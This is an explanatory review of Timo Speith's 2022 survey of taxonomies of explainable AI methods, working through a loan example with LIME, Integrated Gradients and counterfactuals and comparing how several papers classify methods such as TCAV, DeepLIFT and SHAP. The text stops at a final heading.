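# Timo Speith's "A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods"

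## The paper, its origin and the distinctions it starts from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make AI systems and their outputs understandable to people. The field exists because many AI systems rely on opaque models, such as deep neural networks, which are so complex that even experts cannot follow how they reach their outputs. XAI researchers have developed many techniques for explaining models, and a growing number of taxonomies that sort those techniques into named categories. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (2022), Timo Speith compared eleven papers that contain or discuss such taxonomies. He found four ways of building them, showed that the taxonomies often disagree, and proposed a combined taxonomy, a database and a decision tree for choosing among the techniques, which he calls explainability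 methods.

Speith was responding partly to the volume of XAI research. The field began in the 1980s and revived in the years before his paper, by which time it was producing well over several hundred publications a year. Newcomers found it hard to get started and experienced researchers found it hard to keep up, so overviews multiplied. Speith counted six taxonomies from 2021 alone, leaving out a seventh that he reviews, a book chapter by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) is an overview of other overviews. Readers who wanted a guide to the field first had to choose among overviews that used different categories and sometimes put the same method in different places.

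### Speith, the EIS project and the eleven papers

Speith studied philosophy and computer science at Saarland University and earned his doctorate in philosophy there with a dissertation published in 2023. He is now a lecturer at Bayreuth, according to the University of Bayreuth's staff page *Dr. Timo Speith*. Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), the project that partly paid for the review, brought together researchers in informatics, law, philosophy and psychology from Saarland University, TU Dortmund University and the University of Bayreuth. They studied how explanations help AI systems meet social demands such as responsible decision-making. The Volkswagen Foundation's project database lists a planning grant for EIS of €149,900 for 1 April to 31 December 2019 and a full grant of €1,859,990 for 1 May 2021 to 31 May 2024. The German Research Foundation also funded the paper. Speith states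 that neither funder had any part in preparing or approving it.

The eleven papers date from 2019 to 2021. Speith picked them as representative of the field, without giving search terms or rules for inclusion, and calls the result "by no means a systematic review". The papers are not wholly independent of each other. One, a 2021 paper on what different stakeholders want from XAI, is by Markus Langer, Speith and six colleagues, and two others share Guidotti and several co-authors. A few clashing examples are enough to show that taxonomies clash, which is his main point, but a hand-picked sample cannot establish that the same points hold, as he believes, for taxonomies he did not examine.

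### How LIME would explain a refused loan

Speith uses a denied loan as one example of why explanations matter. The applicant should be able to find out whether the decision rested on valid criteria or on something like a stand-in for skin colour. The same case can show how an explainability method works. All the numbers that follow are invented.

A bank uses an opaque model to score how likely applicants are to repay a loan, from 0 to 1, based on their income and debt. The bank lends at 0.50 or above. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and a debt of €15,000 scores 0.40, so the bank refuses the loan. To find out why, the bank uses LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known XAI methods. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it.

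LIME starts by generating made-up applicants, a step called perturbation. For numerical inputs, it draws random values from a normal distribution and rescales them with the means and standard deviations of the training data, as *Explainable Predictive Modeling for Limited Spectral Data* (2022) describes. Only some of the made-up applicants resemble the real one. LIME then runs each of them through the bank's model and records the score, without using the model's internal workings.

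Next, each made-up applicant receives a weight according to its closeness to the real one. The formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. If €10,000 of income or of debt counts as one unit of distance, and σ is 1, five samples might look like this:

| Made-up applicant | Income | Debt | Model's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
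| A | €35,000 | €15,000 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| B | €25,000 | €15,000 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| C | €30,000 | €10,000 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| D | €30,000 | €20,000 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| E | €70,000 | €15,000 | 0.62 | 0.0000001 |

LIME now fits a simple model to these scores, usually a linear one, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted squared errors as small as possible. Here the result is

score ≈ 0.40 + 0.012 × (income − 30) − 0.030 × (debt − 15),

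with income and debt in thousands of euros. A real run needs far more samples (Ribeiro and colleagues timed theirs with 5,000). Where there are many inputs, it first selects a small number of them so that the explanation stays short.

The coefficients give the explanation. Near this applicant, another €1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.030 and another €1,000 of income raises it by 0.012. An applicant may well ask how much their debt counted against them, which these slopes can't show without a point of comparison. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, multiply each slope by the applicant's distance from the average in the training data. If the average applicant earns €40,000 and owes €8,000, this applicant's debt lowered their score by 0.21 and their income lowered it by 0.12.

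The fitted formula is a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates an opaque one, here only near one input. For applicant E it gives 0.88, while the bank's model gives 0.62. This mismatch doesn't contradict Ribeiro and colleagues, who aimed only for explanations that are faithful near a single prediction. They also warned that if the opaque model is highly nonlinear even near that prediction, a faithful linear explanation may not exist. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples and showing the result to the user.

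### Three distinctions and their hard cases

Most of the eleven papers share three distinctions, and these are the only general agreement Speith found.

One distinction concerns stage. A post-hoc method explains a model after training, as LIME does. An ante-hoc approach builds a model that people can understand from the start, which for the bank might mean a short list of rules. Post-hoc methods also differ in applicability. LIME is model-agnostic because it needs only inputs and scores, so the bank could replace its neural network with any other kind of model and run the same procedure. A model-specific method works only on certain kinds. One common type needs access to a neural network's internals to compute gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. The remaining distinction is scope. A local explanation, such as LIME's explanation of the refusal, covers a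 single prediction, while a global one covers the model as a whole.

Speith uses a very large decision tree to suggest that the local-global distinction, which authors often reserve for post-hoc methods, makes sense for ante-hoc ones too. Suppose the bank replaces its neural network with a decision tree, which classifies each application through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every series has twenty questions, the tree can have more than a million endpoints. Nobody could understand the whole tree, but a loan officer could still trace the twenty answers behind one refusal.

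I̶t also puts pressure on the ante-hoc category itself.

Speith counts decision trees, linear regression, rule-based learners and several other kinds of model as ante-hoc explainable only when they are not too large, and accepts that larger ones may need post-hoc methods. A model's type alone therefore does not determine whether people can understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues had made a similar point about linear models with hundreds or thousands of relevant inputs. Small models are not always understandable either. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, examined models that add up one curve per input, which many researchers treat as plainly understandable. Different sets of curves can produce the same predictions, so the curve an analyst reads for an input such as debt may be only one of several that fit equally well. John asks researchers to be more restrained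 in calling such models interpretable.

Many authors call the ante-hoc route "transparent model design", but Speith avoids the name because readers tend to equate transparency with understanding. Anyone with access to a neural network's weights can inspect every number in it and most likely still have no idea why it refused the loan. A model can also be understandable but hidden. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is a trade secret, but judging from its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it. The name "ante-hoc" makes no claim about visibility, but it still suggests a model that people can follow, and they can't follow the tree with a million endpoints.

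In one of the eleven papers, Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach also add a middle category to scope, putting "cohort" explanations between local and global ones. The bank's auditors, for example, might want to know why the model gives low scores to applicants under 25. Explaining one refusal would not answer that, and a ranking of inputs across all applicants could hide the reason. Sokol and Flach also place a "model class-specific" category between model-agnostic and model-specific, so two of the three distinctions look more like scales than two-way choices.

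### Does explainability cost performance?

Speith gives the usual reason why a bank might not build an understandable model from the start, which is that ante-hoc explainable models do not commonly match the accuracy of opaque ones. He notes in a footnote that Rudin disagrees. He returned to the dispute a year later in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023), which defines the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa.

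Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. One of her best examples is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which entrants had to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that understandable models performed just as well on FICO's data, and that an additive model that people could understand as a whole won one of the prizes. She also reports that when she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results made it possible to find and repair faults in the data, which improved performance significantly.

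Rudin's general argument rests on what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that do nearly as well as the best one on a given dataset. If that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. Crook and colleagues reply that she has not shown that the set is usually large, or that a large one must contain a simple model. Even if it does, somebody has to find that model, and finding the best decision tree is computationally hard. Rudin concedes the difficulty but answers it in at least one case, where an algorithm called CORELS took under a minute to find a three-rule model. Using only age, sex and prior offences, that model was about as accurate on Florida data as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors.

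Images and language are harder for Rudin. Crook and colleagues point out that decades of work with hand-made features gave poor results there, until deep networks learned their own features. Rudin's counterexample is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical heads or feathers, with roughly the same accuracy as the opaque network it came from. This result is encouraging for bird photographs, but it isn't a general one. The two positions are closer than they sound, because there can be a trade-off on some tasks and none on credit data.

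Crook and colleagues then add time to the definition. In their revised version, "PET+", performance and explainability compete when developers have a fixed amount of time, and more time may improve both. They want time considered for opaque models too, since a team that spends months designing good features for a simple model could have spent those months working out what a neural network does.

Rudin's other main objection is to post-hoc explanation itself. She argues that an explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly could replace it, so any real explanation must be wrong somewhere. Crook and colleagues think this applies mainly to model-agnostic methods, but their own evidence is mixed. Of the model-specific methods they cite from one test, some passed and one, Guided Backpropagation, failed. Selbæk and Hammer have since measured the problem for LIME by turning explanations back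 into predictors and checking how much of the variation in the original model's outputs these could reproduce. LIME's explanations reproduced 54%, and those from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from the inputs, reproduced 80%. When the contributions could be rescaled, LIME rose to 76% and SHAP to 82%. LIME's coefficients carried much of the right information but were too small. For the refused applicant, LIME could therefore rank debt correctly above income while understating both effects. The test is a little unfair to LIME because it mostly combines local explanations into one global predictor, which is not what Ribeiro and colleagues designed them for.

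Recent evidence on accuracy favours Rudin for tables of data like those a bank has. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on twenty such datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Selbæk and Hammer's figures show a small gap. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking of cases scores 1, opaque models averaged 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a plain linear model 0.883. Since 0.917 is an average over four kinds of opaque model, the best one for a particular dataset may be further ahead. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen understandable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly aim for sparse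 models took significantly longer to train. This fits PET+ fairly well, although computing time is only part of what Crook and colleagues meant by time.

Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap in accuracy to interactions between inputs, as when a large debt matters only for people with low incomes. Neither an additive model nor an explanation that gives one curve per input can represent these interactions. They prove that when the inputs are statistically independent, the best such explanation loses exactly as much as the best additive model. If a bank explains its opaque model this way, its predictions still benefit from the interactions, but the explanation given to the applicant omits them.

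## Four ways of sorting explanation methods

The eleven papers share the distinctions of stage, applicability and scope but otherwise differ, and Speith divides them into four groups by how they build their taxonomies. One paper sorts methods mainly by how they get information out of a model, and another by what they produce. Five papers describe each method on several independent dimensions, and four arrange methods in a tree that mixes all of these criteria.

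### How a method gets its information

The functioning-based approach, as Speith calls it, sorts methods by "the way an explainability method extracts information from an ML model", a definition he says he finds hard to make more precise. He takes three categories from his main example, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019), the opening chapter of a book on explaining deep learning.

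Methods that use local perturbations change an input and record what happens to the output. To explain how a network classified a photograph, a researcher can mask one patch at a time and measure how far the score falls. Methods that leverage structure use the model's internals. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation starts from a network's output and uses fixed rules to distribute the prediction back through the network until every input pixel has a share. Meta-explanation analyses explanations that other methods have produced. Samek and Müller describe a method that groups similar heat maps, which are images that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. For a model that recognised horses in photographs, it found four groups, and in two of them the model was responding to a copyright tag.

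Speith adds two categories from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications. Architecture modification means changing the model itself so that other methods can explain it better or people can follow it directly. An example is replacing one type of layer in an image network with another. Extracting examples means finding or generating cases that represent what the model has learned, such as the training photographs it classifies with the most certainty.

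Speith thinks this approach serves people who want to develop new methods, since it shows them the working principles already in use. Samek and Müller's chapter supports his view. Developers can learn from it that masking is slow because the model has to run again for every change, while Layer-wise Relevance Propagation needs one forward and one backward pass through the network.

The categories overlap. Speith's example of leveraging structure is the use of gradients, but Samek and Müller put gradients under local perturbations. Both choices are reasonable, since a gradient comes from the network's internals and measures the response to a very small change in the input.

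### What a method produces

Speith describes three categories in the result-based approach: feature importance (a score for each input), surrogate models and examples. He thinks the approach serves people choosing a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. He argues that most users can quickly understand an example or a ranking of inputs, while surrogate models are for people with a solid background in machine learning.

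The only paper he assigns to this approach, *Artificial intelligence explainability* by McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), is written for such readers, namely designers, safety engineers, service providers and regulators who must decide which methods to use or require. In its main example, two neural networks predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. The team then applied DeepLIFT, which scores each input by comparing the network's activity with that on a neutral reference input. The slightly less accurate network relied very little on ethnicity, gender or age, and more on the factors that clinicians normally consider. The other relied more on age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn that ignoring such characteristics does not make a model fair, but the scores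 at least show a regulator what to ask about, and the regulator hardly needs to know how DeepLIFT calculates them to use them in this way.

"Examples" is a less helpful category for someone choosing a method, because a doctor and a developer could both ask for examples and need entirely different kinds. McDermid and colleagues include counterfactual explanations in the category, which could show what would have to change before a patient could leave hospital. They also include influential instances, the training cases that most shaped the model, but consider these more useful to developers during training than as direct explanations.

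McDermid and colleagues use only two headings for complex models, feature importance and example-based methods, and have no surrogate category. They mention surrogates in one sentence about simple models and list LIME under feature importance. Speith's table of comparable categories correctly leaves their surrogate entry blank, but his description of the approach could easily lead readers to think all three categories come from them.

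### Does either question work alone?

Speith objects that each approach gives only half the information. Methods that work in the same way can produce different results. LIME and the masking of image patches both use perturbation, but LIME produces a surrogate and masking produces scores. Methods that work differently can also produce the same kind of result, since a surrogate can come from a model's internals instead of from perturbation. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a method that takes the most representative rules directly from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

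His case gets stronger when examples go into the comparison as well. Samek and Müller discuss activation maximisation, which alters a grey image until the network responds to it as strongly as possible to, say, "car", and so produces a typical car as the network has learned it. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats*, list Representer Points, which uses a network's internal activations to pick out important training examples. Every combination of these two ways of working and three results then has at least one method:

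| | Feature importance | Surrogate model | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Local perturbations** | Masking image patches | LIME | Activation maximisation |
| **Leveraging structure** | Layer-wise Relevance Propagation | Rules taken from a random forest | Representer Points |

Functioning and result are therefore separate questions, and a good description of a method answers both. They are more doubtful as separate approaches to building taxonomies, because each approach has only one example, and that example also sorts partly by the other criterion. Samek and Müller have a fourth heading, "Explaining with Surrogates", which Speith leaves out of the functioning-based categories because a surrogate is a product. McDermid and colleagues divide feature importance by functioning, into perturbation-based and gradient-based methods. Speith says that the two papers follow their approaches only "in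 large parts" and "mostly", but he compiled both lists of categories himself, partly from papers that he assigns to other approaches.

Another difficulty, which Speith concedes in a footnote, is that meta-explanation could count as a product instead of a way of functioning. He keeps it under functioning because its product is often a set of feature scores, and because words ending in "-ion" can name either a process or a product. The horse photographs fit this reasoning poorly, because there the method turned heat maps, which already show feature relevance, into a list of the strategies the model was using.

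### Sorting by independent dimensions

The approach Speith calls conceptual describes each method on several dimensions, mainly stage, applicability and scope, instead of using a single list of categories. He applies the name only to the five papers that organise their classification around these dimensions. These are the two papers by Guidotti and colleagues, the paper on stakeholders by Langer, Speith and others, Vilone and Longo's review, and *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019).

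The dimensions are mostly independent, but applicability makes sense only for post-hoc methods, because an ante-hoc model is its own explanation, which cannot be transferred to another model. The approach's great advantage is that anyone can add a dimension without rebuilding the rest, which Speith calls its "plug-and-play nature". He recommends the approach to people who want a solid overview of the field, and as a starting point for work across disciplines.

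Vilone and Longo used this flexibility to add output format. They searched Google Scholar, followed up the references in what they found, and ended with more than 200 articles that proposed new methods. They sorted these by scope, stage, type of problem, type of input data and the format of the explanation. The refused loan from the earlier example shows how the formats differ:

- A numerical explanation gives the contributions, such as −0.21 for debt and −0.12 for income.
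- A rule might read "IF income is at most €35,000 AND debt is at least €15,000 THEN refuse".
- A textual explanation is a sentence telling the applicant that the size of their debt was the main reason.
- A visual explanation could be a chart with a long bar for debt and a shorter one for income.
- A mixed explanation combines formats, as a chart with a written caption does.

Vilone and Longo think that rules suit developers, who need to see a model's logic accurately, and that the general public prefers a story about which inputs mattered most. Numbers are compact, but many people find them dull and hard to understand. These suggestions are sensible, but a method's format is not always fixed. Vilone and Longo class two methods, Explain and IME, as numerical but show their output as a bar chart. The format a loan applicant sees may depend as much on whoever designs the screen as on the method.

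Sokol and Flach had already included output format as a dimension, under the name "explanatory medium", with numerical summaries, visualisations, text, formal arguments and mixtures as the options. Vilone and Longo present it as a dimension that no published survey had considered, but their contribution was to apply it to a large body of methods.

Sokol and Flach went much further with dimensions than anyone else in the sample. They propose that every explainability method should come with a fact sheet, rather like the nutrition label on food, covering 36 requirements under five headings:

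| Heading | Number of requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 9 | Type of problem, scope, computing cost |
| Operational | 10 | Intended audience, whether users can ask follow-up questions |
| Usability | 11 | Brevity, fit with what the user already believes |
| Safety | 4 | Leaks of training data, stability when the method runs again |
| Validation | 2 | User studies, synthetic experiments |

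Many of these would matter to the bank. Under usability, Sokol and Flach ask whether people can act on an explanation. An applicant told that they have too many open loans can pay one back, but an applicant told that they are too old can't change their age. Under safety, they ask how much an explanation reveals about the model, since a customer who collects enough exact thresholds could learn to game it. They prepared a sheet for LIME as a demonstration. Other researchers had already found that LIME's explanations were unstable and not always as local as intended, and Sokol and Flach believe that a list like theirs could have prevented some of these problems.

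Speith objects that so many dimensions destroy the overview that a taxonomy should provide. He softens this in a footnote, saying that Sokol and Flach "do not directly attempt to offer a taxonomy" so much as a comprehensive list of attributes. They call it a taxonomy in their abstract, so the criticism is fair, but it applies mainly to readers who try to take in all 36 requirements at once. Sokol and Flach expect readers to take as much or as little as they want, and the five headings are short enough to serve as an overview. Filling in the sheets may be a bigger obstacle. Sokol and Flach acknowledge that completing a sheet for even one method takes a lot of work, and that some entries need argument or user studies because they have no single correct answer.

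Speith also objects that the core dimensions are too technical. A psychologist may want to know whether a method's explanations suit the way people think, not whether the method is model-agnostic. He credits two of the five papers with trying to correct this. Vilone and Longo consider which formats suit which readers, and Langer and colleagues connect the technical dimensions to the people who need explanations. For example, someone refused a loan probably wants a local explanation, while a regulator is more concerned with discrimination across all applicants.

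Speith could have credited Sokol and Flach too. Many of their eleven usability requirements come from social science, including whether an explanation agrees with the recipient's existing beliefs and whether it contains anything surprising. The longest list in the sample is therefore also the one that best avoids the technical bias he criticizes, so his two objections conflict. Adding psychological dimensions to the core means giving up some of the simplicity he values.

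### The tree that mixes the questions

The remaining four papers follow what Speith calls the mixed approach. They are the surveys by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis, and the 2021 reviews by Plamen Angelov and colleagues and by Dang Minh and colleagues. Their trees first separate ante-hoc from post-hoc explainability and then divide post-hoc methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones. The four categories below that are explanation by simplification (which covers surrogates), explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

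Speith objects to this lowest level. Placing the four categories side by side suggests that each method belongs in one of them, but they describe different aspects of a method. Simplification is how it works, feature relevance is the result it gives, "visual" is the format of that result and "local" is its scope. LIME fits all four. For the refused loan, it replaced the bank's model with a simple formula whose coefficients showed how much income and debt mattered. The bank could show those coefficients as a bar chart, and the explanation concerned one applicant. Anyone looking for LIME in such a tree would have to guess which category the tree's authors had chosen.

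The definitions in the original papers support him. Belle and Papantonis write that local explanations typically approximate the model around the case the user wants to explain. They define simplification as approximating an opaque model with a simpler one. LIME fits both definitions, but their comparison table lists it only under simplification.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do offer a rule that could decide such cases. They divide post-hoc methods first by the author's intention, then by technique and finally by type of data. In principle this gives every method one place, even if it has features of several categories, but intentions can be mixed too. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME's surrogate to be both simple and locally faithful, so their intention fits two categories. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also define six types of post-hoc explanation, Speith's four plus text and examples,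 which leaves even more room for overlap.

Speith also objects that the trees of Angelov and colleagues and of Belle and Papantonis leave visual and local explanations out of the model-specific branch. He sees no basis for this. A heat map made from a network's gradients, for example, is model-specific, visual and local. The gap may have arisen because the model-specific methods that Belle and Papantonis review in detail are those for random forests, and most of the methods they found for such models worked by simplification or feature relevance. That finding is reasonable for random forests, but in the tree it appears to apply to every kind of model.

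Speith names Minh and colleagues as a notable exception because they say that some methods belong in several categories. Belle and Papantonis deserve a little credit too, because they warn of "considerable overlap" among the notions they discuss, including types of explanation, and note that visualisations mostly accompany other techniques. But their warning is more general, and a reader who looks only at the tree will miss it.

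This makes Speith's recommendation of the mixed approach rather awkward. He considers it the best for newcomers because it combines the most important distinctions and because the papers that use it, especially those by Barredo Arrieta et al. and Minh et al., cover many methods. But he also advises caution with these taxonomies and calls what their layout suggests "highly misleading". Newcomers are the least likely to notice that the categories overlap. They would do better to use these surveys as catalogues of methods and to ask separately, for each method, how it works, what it produces, what form the explanation takes and how much of the model it covers.

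## Why the same method gets different names and places

These surveys don't match each other. Speith describes three general challenges: category names can mislead, authors disagree about which categories are important, and they sometimes classify the same method differently. These challenges compound each other, because a reader who finds LIME under two headings has to know whether the headings mean the same thing before deciding whether the authors disagree. Speith supports his argument with two comparison tables, but the original papers show that much of the disagreement in the tables is about terminology.

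### Misleading names

Some differences in naming are harmless. Speith thinks that any competent English speaker can see the connection between "feature-oriented methods", "feature relevance explanation" and "feature importance methods". "Explanation by simplification" is more confusing, because several papers use it for surrogate models, while a newcomer might expect a method that simplifies the original model, which is closer to what Speith calls architecture modification. In the loan example, a surrogate leaves the bank's network unchanged and imitates it with a formula, while modifying the network could change who gets a loan.

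The papers' definitions mostly clear this up, so the name is mainly a problem for people who look only at the headings or the diagram. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write that these techniques rebuild "a whole new system" based on the trained model. That is an odd description of LIME, though, because its formula imitates the bank's model only for cases close to one applicant's.

Speith traces the problem to the field's basic vocabulary, since authors do not clearly separate "explainability" from "interpretability". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that authors still often use "interpretability", "explanation" and "attribution" interchangeably. Sarpong and Commey reserve "attribution" for dividing a single prediction, and use "interpretability" to mean how far a person can predict, audit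 or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone.

### Categories that only some papers have

Speith's first table lines up similar categories from five papers: a 2021 review by Angelov, Almeida Soares and colleagues, in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, and papers by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, Belle and Papantonis, McDermid and colleagues, and Samek and Müller. He leaves out Minh and colleagues because their taxonomy is mostly the same as that of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues.

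| Shared category | Names in the five papers | Empty for |
|---|---|---|
| Feature relevance | Feature-oriented methods; feature relevance explanation; feature importance methods; local perturbations (as an example) | None |
| Surrogates | Surrogate models; explanation by simplification; explaining with surrogates | McDermid and colleagues |
| Visual | Pixel-based methods; visual explanation | McDermid and colleagues; Samek and Müller |
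| Examples | Explanation by example; example-based methods | Angelov and colleagues; Samek and Müller |
| Local | Local methods; local explanations | McDermid and colleagues; Samek and Müller |

Seven of the 25 cells are empty, and only feature relevance has an entry for every paper. Some categories appear in only one taxonomy, such as the "human-centric methods" of Angelov and colleagues or the textual explanations of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Speith accepts that authors with different focuses will naturally choose different categories. But he objects to how large the differences are, since he would expect them in a taxonomy's details rather than in its most important categories.

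Six of the seven gaps are in the taxonomies by McDermid and colleagues and by Samek and Müller, who discuss the missing ideas elsewhere. McDermid and colleagues treat local versus global as a separate dimension and visualisation as a way of presenting any explanation, and they mention surrogates in their sentence on simple models. Samek and Müller list explanations of individual predictions and explanations with representative examples among their four types of explanation. They discuss heat maps at length, although "visual" is not one of their headings for methods. They also say that their overview of methods leaves out those that find influential examples.

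These gaps mostly reflect how the authors organized their papers, so they are weak evidence that they disagree about what is important. The full row is also less certain than it looks, because "local perturbation" describes how a method works, and such methods do not always produce feature scores.

### Seven methods in five taxonomies

The second table shows where five papers place seven well-known methods. Vilone and Longo replace Barredo Arrieta and colleagues here. Their column gives output formats, which Speith includes to show that format does not depend on how a method works or what result it gives. These are his entries, with "LRP" for layer-wise relevance propagation:

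| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller | Vilone and Longo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | – | Local | Example-based | – | – |
| TCAV | Concept models | – | – | Meta-explanation | Numerical |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations | Visual |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure | Visual |
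| LRP | Pixel-based | – | – | Leveraging structure | Visual |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | – | Numerical |
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates | Mixed |

Speith considers counterfactuals and TCAV the clearest cases and writes that their classifications "do not coincide in the slightest". But only two papers classify counterfactuals, and only two give TCAV a category other than an output format.

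### Counterfactuals and TCAV

A counterfactual explanation is a made-up case that is as similar as possible to the real one but gets a different decision. In the invented loan example, the applicant earned €30,000, owed €15,000 and scored 0.40, but the bank required 0.50. Reducing the debt to €11,500 would have raised the score just above 0.50, and increasing the income to €40,000 would have raised it to exactly 0.50. Either change would reverse the refusal, so the bank needs a measure of distance to decide which made-up applicant is closer to the real one. McDermid and colleagues call the choice of measure an open research question.

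Speith's entries for counterfactuals are "local" and "example-based", and both are right, because the method uses an example to explain a single decision, such as a refusal. The two papers agree that both labels can apply. McDermid and colleagues say that example-based methods normally provide local explanations. In the 2020 preprint of their survey (Speith cites the 2021 journal version), Belle and Papantonis classify counterfactuals as "Local" and mark "Yes" in a column for examples.

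Belle and Papantonis are less consistent. As Speith points out, they describe counterfactuals in their section on simplification, although a counterfactual needs no simpler model. They also discuss feature tweaking, which looks for a similar case that a random forest would classify differently. They class it as feature relevance because the size of each change indicates how important that feature was. The two methods do almost the same thing, but Belle and Papantonis list them under different types in their table. This is better evidence for Speith's third challenge than the clash he chose.

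TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters to a class. A researcher might collect pictures of stripes and find the direction in a network's internal activations that separates them from random pictures. TCAV then measures the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the "zebra" score.

Speith lists TCAV as a "concept model" in Angelov and colleagues' taxonomy and as a "meta-explanation" in Samek and Müller's. He defines meta-explanation as working on explanations that other methods have generated, which doesn't fit TCAV because it works on the network itself. Samek and Müller use the term more broadly. For them it also covers attempts to understand what a network has learned in terms of "human-friendly concepts", such as tests of user-defined concepts. Most of the conflict between the two labels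 therefore comes from Speith narrowing the category but keeping a method that fits only the broader definition.

### Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated Gradients compares an input with a neutral baseline, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the feature's total change. For feature *i*, the score is

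IG*ᵢ*(x) = (x*ᵢ* − x′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x*ᵢ* dα,

where f is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

An example shows why the average is useful. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.1 for every €1,000 of debt up to €10,000 and then stays at 1. For someone who owes €20,000, the gradient is zero, because slightly more or less debt would not change the score. An analyst who looked only at that gradient would conclude that debt was irrelevant. With a baseline of no debt, the gradient is 0.1 on the first half of the line and zero on the second. The average is 0.05, and multiplying it by 20, the debt in thousands of euros, gives 1, so the whole score is attributed to debt.

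DeepLIFT, the method from the ventilator example, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference input and passes the differences back to the inputs as scores. In the debt example, the score differs from the reference score by 1. Debt is the only input, so DeepLIFT gives debt the whole difference, which is the same answer.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works back from the output one layer at a time. Under the simplest rule, if two neurons contributed to an output of 0.8 in a ratio of 3 to 1, the method assigns them 0.6 and 0.2, then divides each share among the neurons that fed into that neuron. The "pixel-based" label that Speith records for Angelov and colleagues suits images, but Samek and Müller also describe uses on other kinds of data, including text.

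Speith finds an apparent reversal between two papers. In his table, McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based, while Samek and Müller put DeepLIFT under leveraging structure and Integrated Gradients under local perturbations.

Speith's entry for DeepLIFT is almost certainly a mistake. After discussing perturbation, McDermid and colleagues turn to gradient-based methods, say that these have several variants, and describe Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They never call DeepLIFT perturbation-based, and their table matching methods to stakeholders lists it only as a local method. They also call perturbation methods "very slow" but DeepLIFT fast, since it needed only a minute or two on a modest computer for their hospital example.

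The placement of Integrated Gradients is correct for both papers, but the papers don't disagree about it. Samek and Müller expressly count gradient methods as local perturbations and mention integrating gradients along a path as one variant. Both papers therefore treat Integrated Gradients as a gradient method, but Samek and Müller put gradient methods under a wider heading.

After these corrections, a smaller disagreement remains over where to place DeepLIFT. McDermid and colleagues group it with Integrated Gradients, citing evidence that DeepLIFT usually approximates that method well. Samek and Müller associate it with layer-wise relevance propagation because the same framework can express both. The choice matters somewhat because Samek and Müller see an advantage in layer-wise relevance propagation avoiding gradients, which can make explanations change abruptly between similar inputs.

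Sarpong and Commey provide a good reason for both groupings. They sort methods by the mathematical choices behind them, and a method can depend on more than one. Integrated Gradients depends on a reference and a path. Layer-wise relevance propagation depends on a conservation rule, which governs how an amount passes back through the network. DeepLIFT depends on both a reference and a conservation rule, so it shares a choice with each of the other two, and an author who places it in only one group has to ignore one of these connections. The mathematical boundaries are also not sharp, since Sarpong and Commey report that one version of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients as the steps between inputs become very small.

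### SHAP and LIME

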